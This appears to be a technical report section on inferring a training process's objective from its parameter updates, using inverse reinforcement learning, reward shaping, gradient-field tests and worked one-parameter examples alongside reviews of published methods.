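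Adam's next buffer contents depend on the gradient, so the transition law again depends on the unknown loss. We can remove this dependence by defining the action as the change in the whole training state, including the buffers. But this greatly increases the number of states, and a noisy agent's policy leaves one free number per state. With 1,000 possible parameter settings and 100 possible buffer contents for each, there are 100,000 free numbers. The noisy model also gives every action some probability, whereas Adam's formulas rule out most combinations of parameter change and buffer change. The rest of the discussion therefore uses plain gradient descent, where the ambiguity is easiest to see.

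### Improvement and low loss

Li and Malik penalize their agent by the loss at its current position, while Sexton and Ren model a searcher that looks for improvement on the best score so far. Except where a source is named, the calculations from here on are original to this report. The simplest of them shows that rewarding an agent for its position is equivalent to rewarding it for improvement when future rewards are discounted.

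Start with a reward for low loss, −(1 − γ)L(θ′), and apply potential shaping with Φ = −L. This adds −γL(θ′) + L(θ), and the result is

−(1 − γ)L(θ′) − γL(θ′) + L(θ) = L(θ) − L(θ′),

which is the improvement. Neither an exactly optimal agent nor a noisy one would behave differently under the two rewards. We can't ask whether a training process "wants" its loss to fall or "wants" it to be low and expect the updates to answer.

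Applying the same shaping to a reward of zero gives L(θ) − γL(θ′). Every update rule is optimal for this reward, including one that never changes the parameters and one that increases the loss. Yet the reward differs from the improvement, L(θ) − L(θ′), only by the factor γ, which might be 0.99, so someone could easily write it down as a natural way to discount progress.

The table gives the total discounted reward (γ = 0.9) for three ways of training the one-parameter model from w = 1, where the loss is 4. Gradient descent uses a learning rate of 0.1.

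| Reward per step | Gradient descent | Never moving | Jumping straight to w = 2.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Improvement, L(θ) − L(θ′) | 3.48 | 0 | 3.6 |
| Low loss, −0.1 L(θ′) | −0.52 | −4 | −0.4 |
| Shaped zero, L(θ) − 0.9 L(θ′) | 4 | 4 | 4 |

The top two rows differ by 4 in every column, so they rank the three rules identically. The bottom row ranks nothing.

These equivalences assume that training runs forever. If it stops after T steps, the shaped zero reward adds up to L(θ₀) − γᵀL(θ_T), so the total depends on the final loss, though after 100 steps at γ = 0.9 that loss has a weight of only about 0.00003. With no discounting, as in Li and Malik's experiments, the final loss has full weight, and rewarding improvement is no longer equivalent to rewarding low loss. The improvements add up to the starting loss minus the final loss, however long the descent took. Penalising the loss at every step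 also penalises slow descent, which is why Li and Malik chose that cost.

The last column of the table shows a more serious problem. Gradient descent isn't optimal for either of the meaningful rewards, because jumping to the minimum does better under both. More generally, if the reward depends only on the parameters and the agent can choose any update, the best next point is the same wherever the agent starts. A noisy agent would likewise draw its next parameters from one fixed distribution, whatever its current parameters. Cao and colleagues prove a special case: if a noisy agent's average update is −Kθ for some constant K, and its reward is quadratic and depends only on the state, then K must be 1, so on average the agent jumps to zero. Real training takes short steps from its current parameters, so if it is optimal for any reward, that reward must depend on the update as well as the parameters.

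### Gradient descent with noise

Theorem 1 of Cao and colleagues supplies all the rewards that would make a given noisy policy optimal, so we can ask it for the rewards behind gradient descent. Let each update be the gradient step plus Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ in every parameter:

Δ = −η∇L(θ) + noise.

The theorem covers finitely many states, so let the parameters lie on a fine grid of bounded size. (They do so in a computer anyway, though not on an evenly spaced one.) The logarithm of a Gaussian probability is a negative multiple of the squared distance from the mean, and the consistent rewards are therefore

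f(θ, Δ) = −(λ/2σ²) |Δ + η∇L(θ)|² + v(θ) − γv(θ + Δ) + constant,

for any function v of the parameters. The constant comes from normalising the probabilities, and it is nearly the same at every θ if the grid is fine compared with σ and its edges are far away. Nothing in the training code corresponds to λ, so the scale of the reward is free too. The noise in real stochastic gradient descent also changes size from place to place, which makes the coefficient of the squared term vary with θ.

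If v is zero, the reward penalises any departure from the gradient step. This is like rewarding the robot for whatever it already does. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour show that a "myopic" reward of this kind, proportional to the logarithm of the policy, exists for every noisy policy whose log-probabilities are bounded. Their proof also covers continuous states and actions when the run has a fixed length, so the ambiguity doesn't come from the grid.

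Multiplying out the square shows where the loss is. With c = λη/σ², the reward for v = 0 is

−(λ/2σ²)|Δ|² − c Δ·∇L(θ) − (cη/2)|∇L(θ)|².

For small updates, Δ·∇L(θ) is approximately the change in the loss, so the middle term is approximately c[L(θ) − L(θ′)], a reward for reducing the loss. The |Δ|² term penalizes movement. The last term penalizes being where the loss is steep, and it exactly cancels the reward that the average gradient step would otherwise receive, so every state has the same value.

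Now choose v = −cL instead. To first order in Δ, the reward becomes

−(λ/2σ²)|Δ|² − (1 − γ)c L(θ′) − (cη/2)|∇L(θ)|².

The same shaping as before turns the reward for improvement into a penalty for high loss, with its coefficient multiplied by 1 − γ, and leaves the updates unchanged. At γ = 0.99, the loss has one hundredth of its previous weight. As γ approaches 1, the loss almost vanishes from the reward, and the agent moves to lower loss only because the value function is higher there.

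For example, in the one-parameter model with λ = 1, η = 0.1 and σ² = 0.1 (so that c = 1) and γ = 0.9, the gradient step at w = 1 is 0.6. With v = 0, and leaving out the constant, the reward is −1.8 for staying put and 0 for the gradient step. With v = −L, the exact formula gives −2.2 for staying and −2.83 for the gradient step, so the step that training takes on average now has the lower reward. The agent still prefers it, because the discounted value of the next state is −1.17 after the step and −3.6 after staying. Adding the reward and this discounted value, the step is better by 1.8 for both choices of v.

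The function v doesn't have to involve the real loss either. Let M be the loss on an unrelated task, and take v = −cM. The resulting reward contains −cM(θ) + γcM(θ′), but the agent that maximises it still performs noisy gradient descent on L. An observer who found this reward might conclude that the process was training the network on two tasks. The observer couldn't discover the mistake from the updates, because M cancels from every comparison between them.

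### One parameter and a quadratic cost

An observer would rightly find that reward contrived. A natural response is to allow only simple rewards, and the obvious candidate after what we have seen is a cost for being far from the minimum plus a cost for moving. Let θ now be the distance from the minimum, w − 2.2. Gradient descent with a learning rate of 0.1 halves this distance at every step, so the observed update is Δ = −0.5θ, without noise. Suppose that the agent pays

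qθ² + Δ²

at each step, where q says how much distance matters compared with movement. It remains to find q.

If the lowest total cost obtainable from θ is Pθ², for some number P, then the agent chooses Δ to minimise

qθ² + Δ² + γP(θ + Δ)².

Setting the derivative with respect to Δ to zero gives Δ = −[γP/(1 + γP)]θ. This equals −0.5θ when γP = 1. Putting that update back into the cost gives Pθ² = qθ² + θ²/4 + θ²/4, so P = q + ½, and therefore

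q = 1/γ − ½.

Without discounting, q is 0.5. With γ = 0.9, it is 0.61. Cao and colleagues' general formula for linear dynamics and quadratic rewards gives the same relation between q and γ. An agent that looks only one step ahead and minimizes q(θ + Δ)² + Δ² halves the distance if q = 1. So the same updates fit both an agent that plans over the whole run without discounting and one that looks a single step ahead but weights distance twice as heavily. Even when q is the only unknown number in the objective, the updates don't determine it unless we know how far ahead the agent looks.

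An advantage of this restricted class is that it excludes some update rules. Raising the learning rate to 0.3 makes the update −1.5θ. The run then overshoots 2.2 at every step, going from w = 1 to 2.8, 1.9 and 2.35, but still converges on it. No q ≥ 0 makes this update optimal, at any discount factor. From θ = 1, the rule moves 1.5 to reach −0.5, when it could have moved only 0.5 to reach +0.5, where all future costs are the same by symmetry. The same argument rules out every update −Kθ with K between 1 and 2, although all of them converge. Algebraically, the optimal K is γP/(1 + γP), which is always below 1 when P ≥ 0.

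In Cao and colleagues' formula, the coefficient of movement changes sign as K passes 1, so the agent is rewarded for moving. This negative movement cost does not save the hypothesis on an unbounded line. The agent has no optimal rule there, because it could collect unlimited reward by swinging back and forth ever more widely.

The overshooting rule is optimal for a cost that mixes position and movement, such as (Δ + 1.5θ)², which is zero for that rule and positive for any other. A similar cost exists for any rule. If the update from θ is U(θ), then the cost |Δ − U(θ)|² makes the rule uniquely optimal, even if U sends the parameters round in circles forever. No record of updates could therefore refute the claim that a training process is optimal for some reward. A record can refute the narrower claim that the process is optimal for a reward of the form −qθ² − Δ², and the updates of ordinary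 gradient descent with a fairly large learning rate do refute it. Assuming optimality gives evidence about the objective only if the possible rewards are restricted.

### Gradient descent does not plan

The agent in the theorems weighs its entire future at every step. Gradient descent computes a gradient and multiplies it by a learning rate, without comparing possible futures or storing or calculating a value function. One could therefore question why we should expect to learn anything by treating a training process as such an agent.

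We want to infer the objective from updates the observer already knows, so a model that only predicts the updates isn't enough. In the quadratic example, our answer for the objective doubled when we changed how far ahead we assumed the agent looked. We therefore can't reply to objections like this as economists often do, by saying that a model only has to predict behaviour and that people may act as if they had solved a problem they never considered.

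A better reply is that gradient descent is exactly optimal for a problem that involves no planning. At each step, consider

L(θ) + ∇L(θ)·Δ + |Δ|²/(2η).

The first two terms approximate the loss by assuming its slope is constant, and the third penalizes movement. Setting the derivative with respect to Δ to zero gives ∇L(θ) + Δ/η = 0, or Δ = −η∇L(θ), which is the gradient step. For the one-parameter model at w = 1, the expression is 4 − 6Δ + 5Δ², which is smallest at Δ = 0.6. So we can describe gradient descent as an optimal agent with γ = 0 that observes only the slope at its current parameters.

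This reading also removes the shaping ambiguity, but only because it assumes γ = 0. The term γv(θ + Δ) then disappears from Theorem 1, and the only freedom left is to add a function of θ, which can't affect the choice of update. In the noisy calculation, the observer could then recover c Δ·∇L(θ) for every update. This would give the gradient everywhere up to a scale factor, and so the loss up to scale and an added constant.

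Inferring the loss from the same updates in four ways shows how much the result depends on the assumption. In each case the penalty on movement is fixed at Δ²/(2η), so only the loss is unknown. The true loss of the one-parameter model, measured from its minimum, is 2.5θ².

| Assumed agent | Inferred loss, η = 0.1 | Inferred loss, η = 0.02 |
|---|---|---|
| Plans ahead, no discounting | 2.5θ² | 0.28θ² |
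| Plans ahead, γ = 0.9 | 3.06θ² | 0.59θ² |
| Looks one step ahead, sees the true loss there | 5θ² | 2.78θ² |
| Looks one step ahead, sees only the slope | 2.5θ² | 2.5θ² |

The top-left answer is correct only by coincidence, because the update happens to halve the distance to the minimum. At the smaller learning rate, each step covers a tenth of the distance, and the undiscounted planner appears to give the loss only a ninth of the correct weight. A planner benefits from each step for the rest of the run, so small steps imply that it gives the loss little weight. The two one-step agents nearly agree when steps are small, because the slope predicts the change in loss well over a short distance.

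The updates may offer some evidence against planning if the agent would know when the run will end. A planner with little time left has less to gain from moving. In the quadratic example with q = 0.5 and no discounting, an agent that is penalized for its position at the start of each step would close 49% of the remaining distance on its fourth-to-last step, then 45%, then 33%, and wouldn't move on its last step. Gradient descent with a fixed learning rate closes 50% every time. More generally, if a noisy agent has the same reward throughout and its policy is the same on the last two steps, then every state it could move to must have the same value on the last step, and its reward is the myopic one. However, engineers often schedule the learning rate to fall towards the planned end of training, which shrinks the updates much as planning would.

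Even if we accept that the process looks only one step ahead, the observer has chosen the penalty for movement. Doubling both the penalty and the loss gives the same updates, and measuring the length of a step differently leads to other optimizers. The one-step reading can also fit any update rule, just as unrestricted rewards could fit any behaviour. For any rule U(θ), the step Δ = U(θ) minimises −U(θ)·Δ + ½|Δ|², even if the rule doesn't descend any function. In gradient descent, the linear term comes from the gradient of a single function L, the same one at every θ. Other update rules need not have this property, and an observer who knows the rule can check whether it does.

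## The training process treated as a gradient follower

A training process usually moves the parameters in a direction that lowers the loss. An observer who assumes only this doesn't have to assign the process a planning horizon. How much the observer can infer about the objective then depends on how closely the updates follow its gradient. Calculations without a named source are original to this report.

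### Updates that only lower the objective

Neuroscientists meet this problem when they ask what a brain's learning rule is for. Bredenberg and Savin (2023), in *Desiderata for normative models of synaptic plasticity*, review attempts to explain why the connections between neurons change as they do. These attempts usually propose an objective and then show that the changes improve it. For a small update Δ, the change in an objective L is approximately ∇L(θ)·Δ. The updates therefore lower L, or at least don't raise it, if

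∇L(θ)·Δ ≤ 0 at every θ.

An appendix to the review proves that this condition can't single out L. Let σ be any differentiable function with a positive slope everywhere, such as the exponential, and consider σ(L) as a rival objective. Suppose the observer sees only where learning ends, at a point θ* with L(θ*) ≤ L(θ) for every θ. Applying σ to both sides preserves the inequality, so θ* also minimises σ(L). Now suppose the observer knows the whole update rule. By the chain rule, the gradient of σ(L) is σ′(L)∇L, a positive multiple of ∇L. If ∇L·Δ is never positive, neither is σ′(L)∇L·Δ, and every update that lowers L also lowers σ(L).

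In the one-parameter model, the first step of gradient descent lowers the loss from 4 to 1.3, its logarithm from 1.39 to 0.26, and its exponential from 55 to 3.7. These three objectives have the same minimum, but if an engineer added a second term, such as a penalty on large parameters, each would give that term a different relative weight.

Some rival objectives that aren't increasing functions of L also meet the condition. Let M(w) be (w − 2.2)² to the left of the minimum and 10(w − 2.2)² to the right. The loss is the same at w = 1.2 and w = 3.2, but M is ten times higher at 3.2. Gradient descent with a learning rate of 0.1 still lowers M at every step, because it approaches 2.2 from one side. Larger steps can rule out M. With a learning rate of 0.3, the first step moves w from 1 to 2.8, which raises M from 1.44 to 3.6.

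Stochastic gradient descent doesn't satisfy even this weak condition at every step. At w = 2.2, drawing the first example moves w to 2.36, and drawing the second moves it to 2.04. Either move raises the loss from 0.4 to 0.464. The observer has to apply the condition to the average update, which is zero at w = 2.2.

Bredenberg and Savin warn against relying too heavily on fit to the updates when choosing among possible objectives. If we say that the objective of a neural system is to do exactly what we observe it doing, the objective fits perfectly but explains nothing and predicts nothing new. The objective of minimizing |Δ − U(θ)|², which makes any update rule U optimal, has this defect. Bredenberg and Savin judge an objective by how many phenomena it explains and how simple it is. But a simple objective can be a side effect of a more complicated one. For example, some researchers proposed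 that synaptic changes serve to balance excitation and inhibition in a cell, while later theories treat the balance as a consequence of learning to predict sensory input.

### Updates that equal the gradient

Now suppose that the observer knows that Δ = −η∇L(θ), knows η, and knows the update at every θ. Dividing by −η gives the gradient everywhere. Adding up the gradient along any path from a to b then gives the difference in loss:

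L(b) − L(a) = −(1/η) ∫ Δ·dθ.

The observer can therefore recover the objective up to a constant. In the one-parameter model with η = 0.1, the update at w is 1.1 − 0.5w, so the gradient is 5w − 11 and the loss is 2.5w² − 11w plus a constant. The true constant is 12.5, but the observer can't infer it from the updates. The observer can tell that the loss falls by 3.6 between w = 1 and the minimum, but not whether it falls to 0.4 or to 400, and so can't tell whether the trained model is any good.

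An observer who knows only that η is constant can recover the loss up to an additive constant and a positive scale factor. If the step size is unknown and can vary from point to point, the observer can recover only the direction of the gradient. Increasing functions of L then become candidates again, because replacing L by σ(L) and dividing the step size at each point by σ′(L) leaves the updates unchanged.

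| Assumption about the updates, known at every θ | Objectives that fit equally well |
|---|---|
| They never raise the objective, to first order | Every function that does not slope upwards along any update, constants included |
| They follow the gradient, with an unknown step size that varies with θ | Increasing functions of L, possibly different ones in separate valleys (and, with one parameter, on the two sides of a minimum) |
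| They follow the gradient, with an unknown constant step size | cL + constant, for any c > 0 |
| They follow the gradient, with a known step size | L + constant |

A record of one run contains updates only at the values of θ that the run visited. For example, gradient descent from w = 1 visits 1.6, 1.9, 2.05 and so on, and its updates give the slope of the loss only at those points. We could add to the loss any function that has zero slope at each visited point, however large it is elsewhere, without changing the run. With many parameters, a run visits a tiny part of the space, and runs from other starting points add information only about the points they visit.

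### A test for gradient fields

The assumption that updates follow a gradient has an advantage over the assumption that they are optimal for some reward, which is that the observer can test it. If L has continuous second derivatives, differentiating it with respect to x and then y gives the same result as differentiating in the opposite order. For two parameters x and y, the updates Δₓ and Δᵧ of gradient descent with a constant step size must therefore satisfy

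∂Δₓ/∂y = ∂Δᵧ/∂x.

If the updates follow the gradient of some function, their Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives of each parameter's update with respect to every parameter, must be symmetric. Conversely, if the Jacobian is symmetric throughout a region without holes, the updates there follow the gradient of some function.

Two models trained against each other can fail the test. Suppose one model has the parameter x and is trained to lower the product xy, while the other has the parameter y and is trained to raise it. With a learning rate of 0.1, the updates are Δₓ = −0.1y and Δᵧ = 0.1x. The derivative of Δₓ with respect to y is −0.1, and the derivative of Δᵧ with respect to x is 0.1. Because these differ, no single objective can produce both updates, even though each model follows a gradient of its own. The updates rotate around the origin. If a single objective existed, moving around the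 circle of radius 1 in the direction of the updates would lower it at a rate of 1 per unit of distance. A full circuit would lower it by about 6.3, which is impossible because the objective must have the same value on returning to the same point.

If each model also has a penalty of half the square of its own parameter, the updates become Δₓ = −0.1(x + y) and Δᵧ = −0.1(y − x). Each step multiplies x² + y² by 0.82, so the parameters spiral in towards zero. The process still isn't gradient descent on x² + y² or any other function, because the cross-derivatives of the updates remain unequal, at −0.1 and 0.1. An observer who checks only whether the updates lower some sensible function would miss this.

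Bredenberg and Savin suggest that a brain may be a collection of systems with partly overlapping goals, in which improving one objective can harm another. They also note that the learning rule of Hopfield networks, a classic model of memory, is useful because of the stable patterns of activity it creates, rather than because it directly minimises an objective. We therefore can't assume that a learning process has a single objective.

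The test needs at least two parameters, because every continuous function of one variable is the derivative of some function. With 1,000 parameters there are 499,500 pairs to compare. An observer who can run the update rule at chosen points can instead pick two random directions u and v, move the parameters slightly along v, measure how much the update changes along u, and then repeat with u and v exchanged. The two measurements agree if the Jacobian is symmetric and almost certainly differ if it isn't, though rounding errors could hide a small asymmetry.

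A record of past updates, however long, can't by itself test whether a training process follows a gradient, because some smooth function has exactly the required gradients at any finite set of distinct points. That function may have to curve sharply between neighbouring points, so the record can count against the gradient assumption if the observer has reason to limit the objective's curvature. Even if the process fails the test, it may still be optimizing an objective by some method other than plain gradient descent.

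### Learning from a learner

In *Learning from a Learner* (2019), Jacq and co-authors introduced a closely related IRL problem, in which the observer watches an agent that is still learning. They assume that the agent improves its policy at every update by soft policy improvement. In the usual form of this procedure, the agent computes the value Q(s, a) of each action, including the bonus for unpredictability, assuming it will then follow its current policy π₁. It then adopts a new policy π₂ with probabilities proportional to exp(Q(s, a)/λ).

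Two successive policies reveal a lot about the reward. Taking logarithms gives Q(s, a) = λ log π₂(a|s) + f(s), where f is an unknown function of the state. But Q is also the immediate reward plus the discounted value of following π₁ from the next state. Combining the two expressions gives

r(s, a) = λ log π₂(a|s) + λγE[K(s′)] + f(s) − γE[f(s′)],

where K(s′) is the average of log(π₁/π₂) over the actions that π₁ takes in s′. The observer can compute the first two terms if λ, γ and the transition law are known. The last two are potential shaping. One update of this kind therefore determines the reward as fully as the finished policy of an entropy-regularised agent would.

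In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from a Gradient-based Learner* (2020), Ramponi, Drappo and Restelli assume that the agent follows the gradient of its expected return, instead of assuming that it improves steadily. This allows for some mistakes, because a gradient step can overshoot and make the policy worse. They also assume that the reward is a weighted sum of q known features, such as the distance to a goal or the size of a movement, so only the weights ω are unknown.

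Let ψ(θ) be the list of expected discounted totals of the features under the policy with parameters θ. The expected return is then ω·ψ(θ). If Ψₜ is the matrix of derivatives of ψ with respect to the parameters at step t, the update is

Δₜ = ηₜ Ψₜ ω.

This is linear in ω, so the observer can find the weights by ordinary least squares. The sum of |Δₜ − ηₜΨₜω|² over all the steps is smallest at

ω̂ = (Σ ηₜ² ΨₜᵀΨₜ)⁻¹ Σ ηₜ ΨₜᵀΔₜ.

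The inverse exists only if every change in the weights would alter the predicted update at some step. The robot that starts in the corridor and goes to the dock with probability π shows how this condition can fail. The reward here has two features, one for each step at the dock and one for each step in the corridor. At π = 0.5, a small increase in π raises the discounted time at the dock at a rate of 2.98 and lowers the discounted time in the corridor at the same rate, because the two always total 10. With a learning rate of 0.01, the update is 0.0298 times the difference between the dock and corridor weights. An observer who sees an update of 0.0298 learns only that the dock is worth 1 more than the corridor. Leaving out the corridor feature makes the answer unique, but only because the analyst has then set its weight to zero.

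### Experiments with learning agents

In practice, the observer must also estimate Ψ from recorded runs of each policy. Ramponi and colleagues prove a bound on the resulting error that shrinks as the number of runs per policy grows. Watching more learning steps reduces only part of the bound. The rest comes from errors in the estimate of Ψ, which bias the least-squares solution and so do not average out.

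The paper's first experiment uses a GridWorld, a grid of squares that the agent moves around, with five areas whose true weights are −3, −1, −5, 7 and 0. The agent learns by a policy-gradient method, and the observer knows the agent's policy parameters. The observer recovers the weights from a single learning step when its gradient estimates are accurate, but needs several steps when it has only five runs of 20 moves per policy. The paper concludes that the bias does little harm in this experiment.

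The recovery of all five weights may be partly due to chance. If the five areas cover the whole grid, the agent is always in exactly one of them, so adding the same number to all five weights doesn't change the exact gradient. The same problem arose with the dock and the corridor. Random errors in the estimate of Ψ can still make the matrix invertible. The true weights also happen to average −0.4, so an observer who assumed an average of zero would be off by only about 0.1 after rescaling the weights to unit length, as the paper does for its comparison.

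In a more realistic version, the observer sees only the agent's behaviour. The algorithm, LOGEL, first fits a policy to each batch of runs (behavioural cloning). It treats the differences between the parameters of successive fitted policies as the updates, then alternates between estimating the learning rates and the reward weights until both converge. Doubling all the learning rates and halving all the weights gives the same fit, so the scale of the reward is no longer identifiable.

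Ramponi and colleagues tested this version on four kinds of learner in the GridWorld, including Q-learning, which estimates the values of actions rather than following a policy gradient. They report that LOGEL recovered the weights for all four. Jacq and co-authors' method failed on the policy-gradient learner and needed more learning steps for two of the others. The Q-learning result suggests that LOGEL can still recover the weights when the gradient assumption is somewhat wrong, at least with five features and a small grid.

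They also used two tasks from the MuJoCo physics simulator, an arm that reaches for a target (Reacher) and a one-legged robot that hops (Hopper). The learner used PPO, whose updates aren't plain gradient steps, and the observers inferred its reward from learning steps 10 to 20. They then trained a new agent on each inferred reward and scored it by the true one. LOGEL's reward worked in both tasks, though learning was slower in Reacher. The reward from Jacq and co-authors' method failed in Hopper. T-REX, which infers a reward by assuming that later behaviour is better than earlier, succeeded in Hopper but not in Reacher.

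Reviewers raised several doubts about these results in the four reviews that NeurIPS published for *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from a Gradient-based Learner* (2020). One pointed out that the MuJoCo tests show the inferred reward leads to good behaviour but don't show it is the right reward. Another noted that LOGEL had informative features that the method of Jacq and co-authors lacked, which could explain the difference in Hopper. Two reviewers were puzzled that in Hopper the agent trained on the inferred reward outperformed the learner trained on the true one. After the rebuttal, one of them still wondered whether the two rewards differed substantially or the gap was noise. A different reward can be easier to learn from, so a higher score doesn't show that the observer found the learner's own reward.

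A preliminary driving experiment in the paper's appendix does compare the weights directly. A simulated car learned over ten updates to enter a main road, and LOGEL inferred the weight its reward gave to each of four features.

| Feature | True weight | Recovered weight |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 0.0017 | 0.0401 |
| Jerk | 0.0003 | 0.0174 |
| Harsh slowing | 0.0000 | 0.0001 |
| Crash | 0.9980 | 0.9424 |

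Ramponi and colleagues describe the recovered weights as quite similar to the true ones. The ranking is correct and the crash weight is close. But a crash counts about 590 times as much as one step of delay under the true weights, and only about 24 times as much under the recovered weights. A car trained on the recovered reward could accept a much higher risk of crashing to save time.

Sivakumar, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Non-Stationary Learning Agents*, represent the reward with a neural network, which removes the need for hand-picked features. They assume a small, known learning rate. A slow learner's policy hardly changes over a few runs, so they group consecutive runs into bundles and clone one policy per bundle. A larger bundle gives more data for each cloned policy but also mixes policies that differ more, and their error bound has terms for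 both effects.

Their agent crosses a 7-by-7 grid to a goal worth 20, with penalties of 2 to 5 on other squares. They recorded 5,000 runs of 15 steps and divided them into 333 bundles of 15 runs. A new policy trained on the inferred reward earned 57.8 on average, compared with 57.5 for the policy trained on the true reward. The shape of the reward began to appear after the first 50 bundles. When they repeated the inference ten times, the estimates varied most on squares that the agent rarely visited, such as the bottom left corner.

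The result depended on the size of the network they used for cloning. The average was 57.8 with 16 hidden units, the same number as in the agent's own network, and 57.9 with 8 or 24, but it fell to 46.9 with 32. Different parameters can produce the same policy, so a cloned network's parameters may differ from the learner's and may not change in the same way. One of the NeurIPS reviewers had raised this problem about the earlier paper. Sivakumar and colleagues reduce it by using only the weights in the last layer. An observer with a record of the actual parameter updates avoids it.

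### Reconstructing a loss without features

Ordinary neural-network training may have no environment and no obvious list of features. *Langevin Dynamics for Adaptive Inverse Reinforcement Learning of Stochastic Gradient Algorithms* (Krishnamurthy and Yin, 2021) proposes a method that needs neither. A series of learners each start at a random point and climb an unknown function R by stochastic gradient steps. The observer subtracts successive parameters to get noisy gradients of R at the points the learners visit.

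Meanwhile, the observer simulates a point α moving through the same parameter space. At each step, α moves partly at random and partly along the latest observed gradient. The gradient counts fully if the learner is close to α and hardly at all if it is far away. Further terms correct for learners starting more often in some places than in others. In the long run, α visits each place in proportion to exp(βR), and the observer recovers R from these visits up to a constant, as in the Malliavin calculus paper described in the opening section. The scale of R remains unknown because β depends on the learners' unknown constant step size.

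The approach has been demonstrated on a constrained decision process and a logistic regression classifier with 124 parameters. Closeness is hard to achieve in so many dimensions. If a gradient's weight falls with distance as a Gaussian curve does, and the learner differs from α by one standard deviation in each of the 124 parameters, the weight is about 10⁻²⁷ of its maximum. The classifier example uses a different version of the algorithm, with several gradients at each step. A network with millions of parameters would be much harder.

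Snow and Krishnamurthy (2023), in *Finite-Sample Bounds for Adaptive Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Passive Langevin Dynamics*, work out how long the simulation must run. After k steps of size ε, the distance between the simulated distribution and the ideal one is at most of the order of

kε√ε + exp(−kε).

The first term grows as errors from the finite steps accumulate, while the second shrinks as the simulation explores. If we ignore the formula's hidden constants, ε = 0.0001 and k = 100,000 give an error of about 0.1. Halving the error takes about four times as many steps. Those constants depend on other settings of the algorithm, so these figures show only how the error scales. Snow and Krishnamurthy also prove that suitable settings can make the error in the reconstructed loss as small as desired, with high probability. They assume a minimum amount of noise in the learner's gradients,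 so the guarantee doesn't cover noiseless gradient descent.

The 2026 Malliavin calculus paper continues this work by addressing the need for gradients at points the learner hasn't visited. The earlier algorithm meets that need by weighting nearby observations.

All these methods assume that an objective exists. Suppose the observer applies the passive Langevin algorithm to the two models that spiral in towards zero, with starting points spread evenly around the origin. The rotation doesn't change how often α visits each distance from the origin, so the observer will reconstruct a multiple of x² + y², which looks like a reasonable loss, even though the process isn't gradient descent on any function. Testing the Jacobian for symmetry first would prevent this mistake.

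### One objective, many rewards

Even a perfect reconstruction of the objective can leave the reward behind it uncertain. Potential shaping changes the total discounted reward of every run by −Φ(s₀), where s₀ is the starting state. If the policy's parameters don't affect where runs start, the expected return changes from J(θ) to

J′(θ) = J(θ) − E[Φ(s₀)].

The last term doesn't depend on θ, so its gradient is zero. An agent that follows the exact gradient of its expected return therefore makes the same updates under both rewards, from every starting point and at every learning rate. Its updates determine everything about J except the constant that separates the two objectives.

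Shaping with Φ = 10 at the dock and Φ = 9 in the corridor replaces the reward for being at the dock with a penalty of 0.9 for staying in the corridor. For a robot that starts in the corridor, this lowers the expected return at π = 0.5 from 8.18 to −0.82 but leaves its slope at 2.98. An observer who knows the shape of the whole curve J(π), but not its height, still cannot tell which reward the robot receives.

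The size of the class of rewards depends on which policies the parameters can express. If they can express every policy, J determines the ranking of all policies. Skalse and Abate's theorem shows that rewards that give the same ranking differ only by shaping, redistribution over next states and positive scaling, apart from rewards on transitions that never occur. Knowing the learning rate also fixes the scale. If the parameters can express only some policies, the class can be larger. For example, the robot with one parameter always stays at the dock, so the reward for leaving has no effect on its updates.

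This also explains why the method of Ramponi and colleagues can return a unique reward. If some combination of their features amounts to potential shaping, its expected total is the same under every policy, and the least-squares matrix isn't invertible. The simplest case is adding a constant to every reward, which is shaping with a constant Φ. The matrix is invertible only when the analyst has chosen features that exclude every such combination, so the choice of features resolves the ambiguity before any data are collected.

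Real learners estimate the gradient from sampled runs, and the sampling noise can carry extra information. REINFORCE, a standard policy-gradient method, multiplies the reward that follows each action by the slope of the logarithm of that action's probability. For "go" at π = 0.5, that slope is 2. If the robot goes at once, the original reward gives it 9 afterwards, so the update is 18 times the learning rate. Under the shaped reward it receives nothing afterwards, so the update is zero. Averaged over all possible runs, the update is 2.98 times the learning rate under either reward. An observer could therefore tell the two rewards apart from individual runs and the updates they produced, but not from the average update alone.

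This extra information can easily disappear, because many learners subtract an estimate of the current state's value from the later reward to reduce noise. If the estimate is exact, the two rewards produce the same update on every run. For the robot that goes at once, the update is 2 × (9 − 8.18) = 1.64 times the learning rate under the original reward and 2 × (0 + 0.82) = 1.64 times under the shaped one.

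A different learning rule can remove the ambiguity even from the average update. Sivakumar and colleagues give a formula for their learner in which each step's reward multiplies the slope for that step's action, and later rewards play no part. Shaping would change such a learner's average updates, because the γΦ(s′) that shaping adds on one step no longer cancels against the −Φ(s′) it adds on the next. The formula assumes that the learner credits each action only with its immediate reward, much as the one-step reading of gradient descent set γ to zero.

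Supervised training has no reward, but its updates leave a similar ambiguity about the data. The loss of the one-parameter model, 2.5w² − 11w + 12.5, comes from two examples that no single w can fit exactly. A different data set, containing only one example with x ≈ 1.58 and y ≈ 3.48, gives a loss of 2.5w² − 11w + 12.1. Full-batch gradient descent makes identical updates on the two losses, although the model ends with an error of 0.4 on the first data set and none on the second.

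## Separating the optimizer from the objective

An observer can recover an objective from a training process's updates only by assuming that the updates are gradient steps. Without that assumption, the observer has to infer both the objective and the optimizer, and different combinations of the two can produce identical updates. Calculations without a named source are original to this report, as is the idea of applying work on human behaviour to training.

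Weight decay is a common example. Many engineers shrink every parameter slightly at each step to discourage large values. Take the one-parameter model, whose loss L has gradient 5w − 11 and a minimum at w = 2.2, and suppose each step subtracts 0.1 times the gradient and also 5% of w. Training then comes to rest at w = 2, where the gradient step of +0.1 cancels the shrinkage of −0.1. Because the updates are the same at every w, we could describe the process either as minimising L with an optimizer whose bias towards zero keeps it from reaching the minimum, or as minimising L + w²/4 exactly by plain gradient descent.

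People pose the same problem. Someone who keeps putting off a task may not want to do it, or may want to do it but struggle to start.

### A policy as a planner applied to a reward

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) describes a person by a reward R and a planner p. The planner maps a reward to a policy, so it contains all of the person's rationality and biases. An observer knows the person's policy, p(R), in every state and looks for a pair (p, R) that produces it.

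"Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents" treats a person's policy as the output of a planner, which is a map from rewards to policies. Its first theorem is that every reward can be paired with a planner that produces the observed policy. The one-line proof is to choose the planner that returns that policy whatever reward it receives. The policy therefore rules out no reward. This is a larger ambiguity than potential shaping, which leaves only one free number per state. Observing the person in more environments need not help, because a planner can return the observed behaviour there too.

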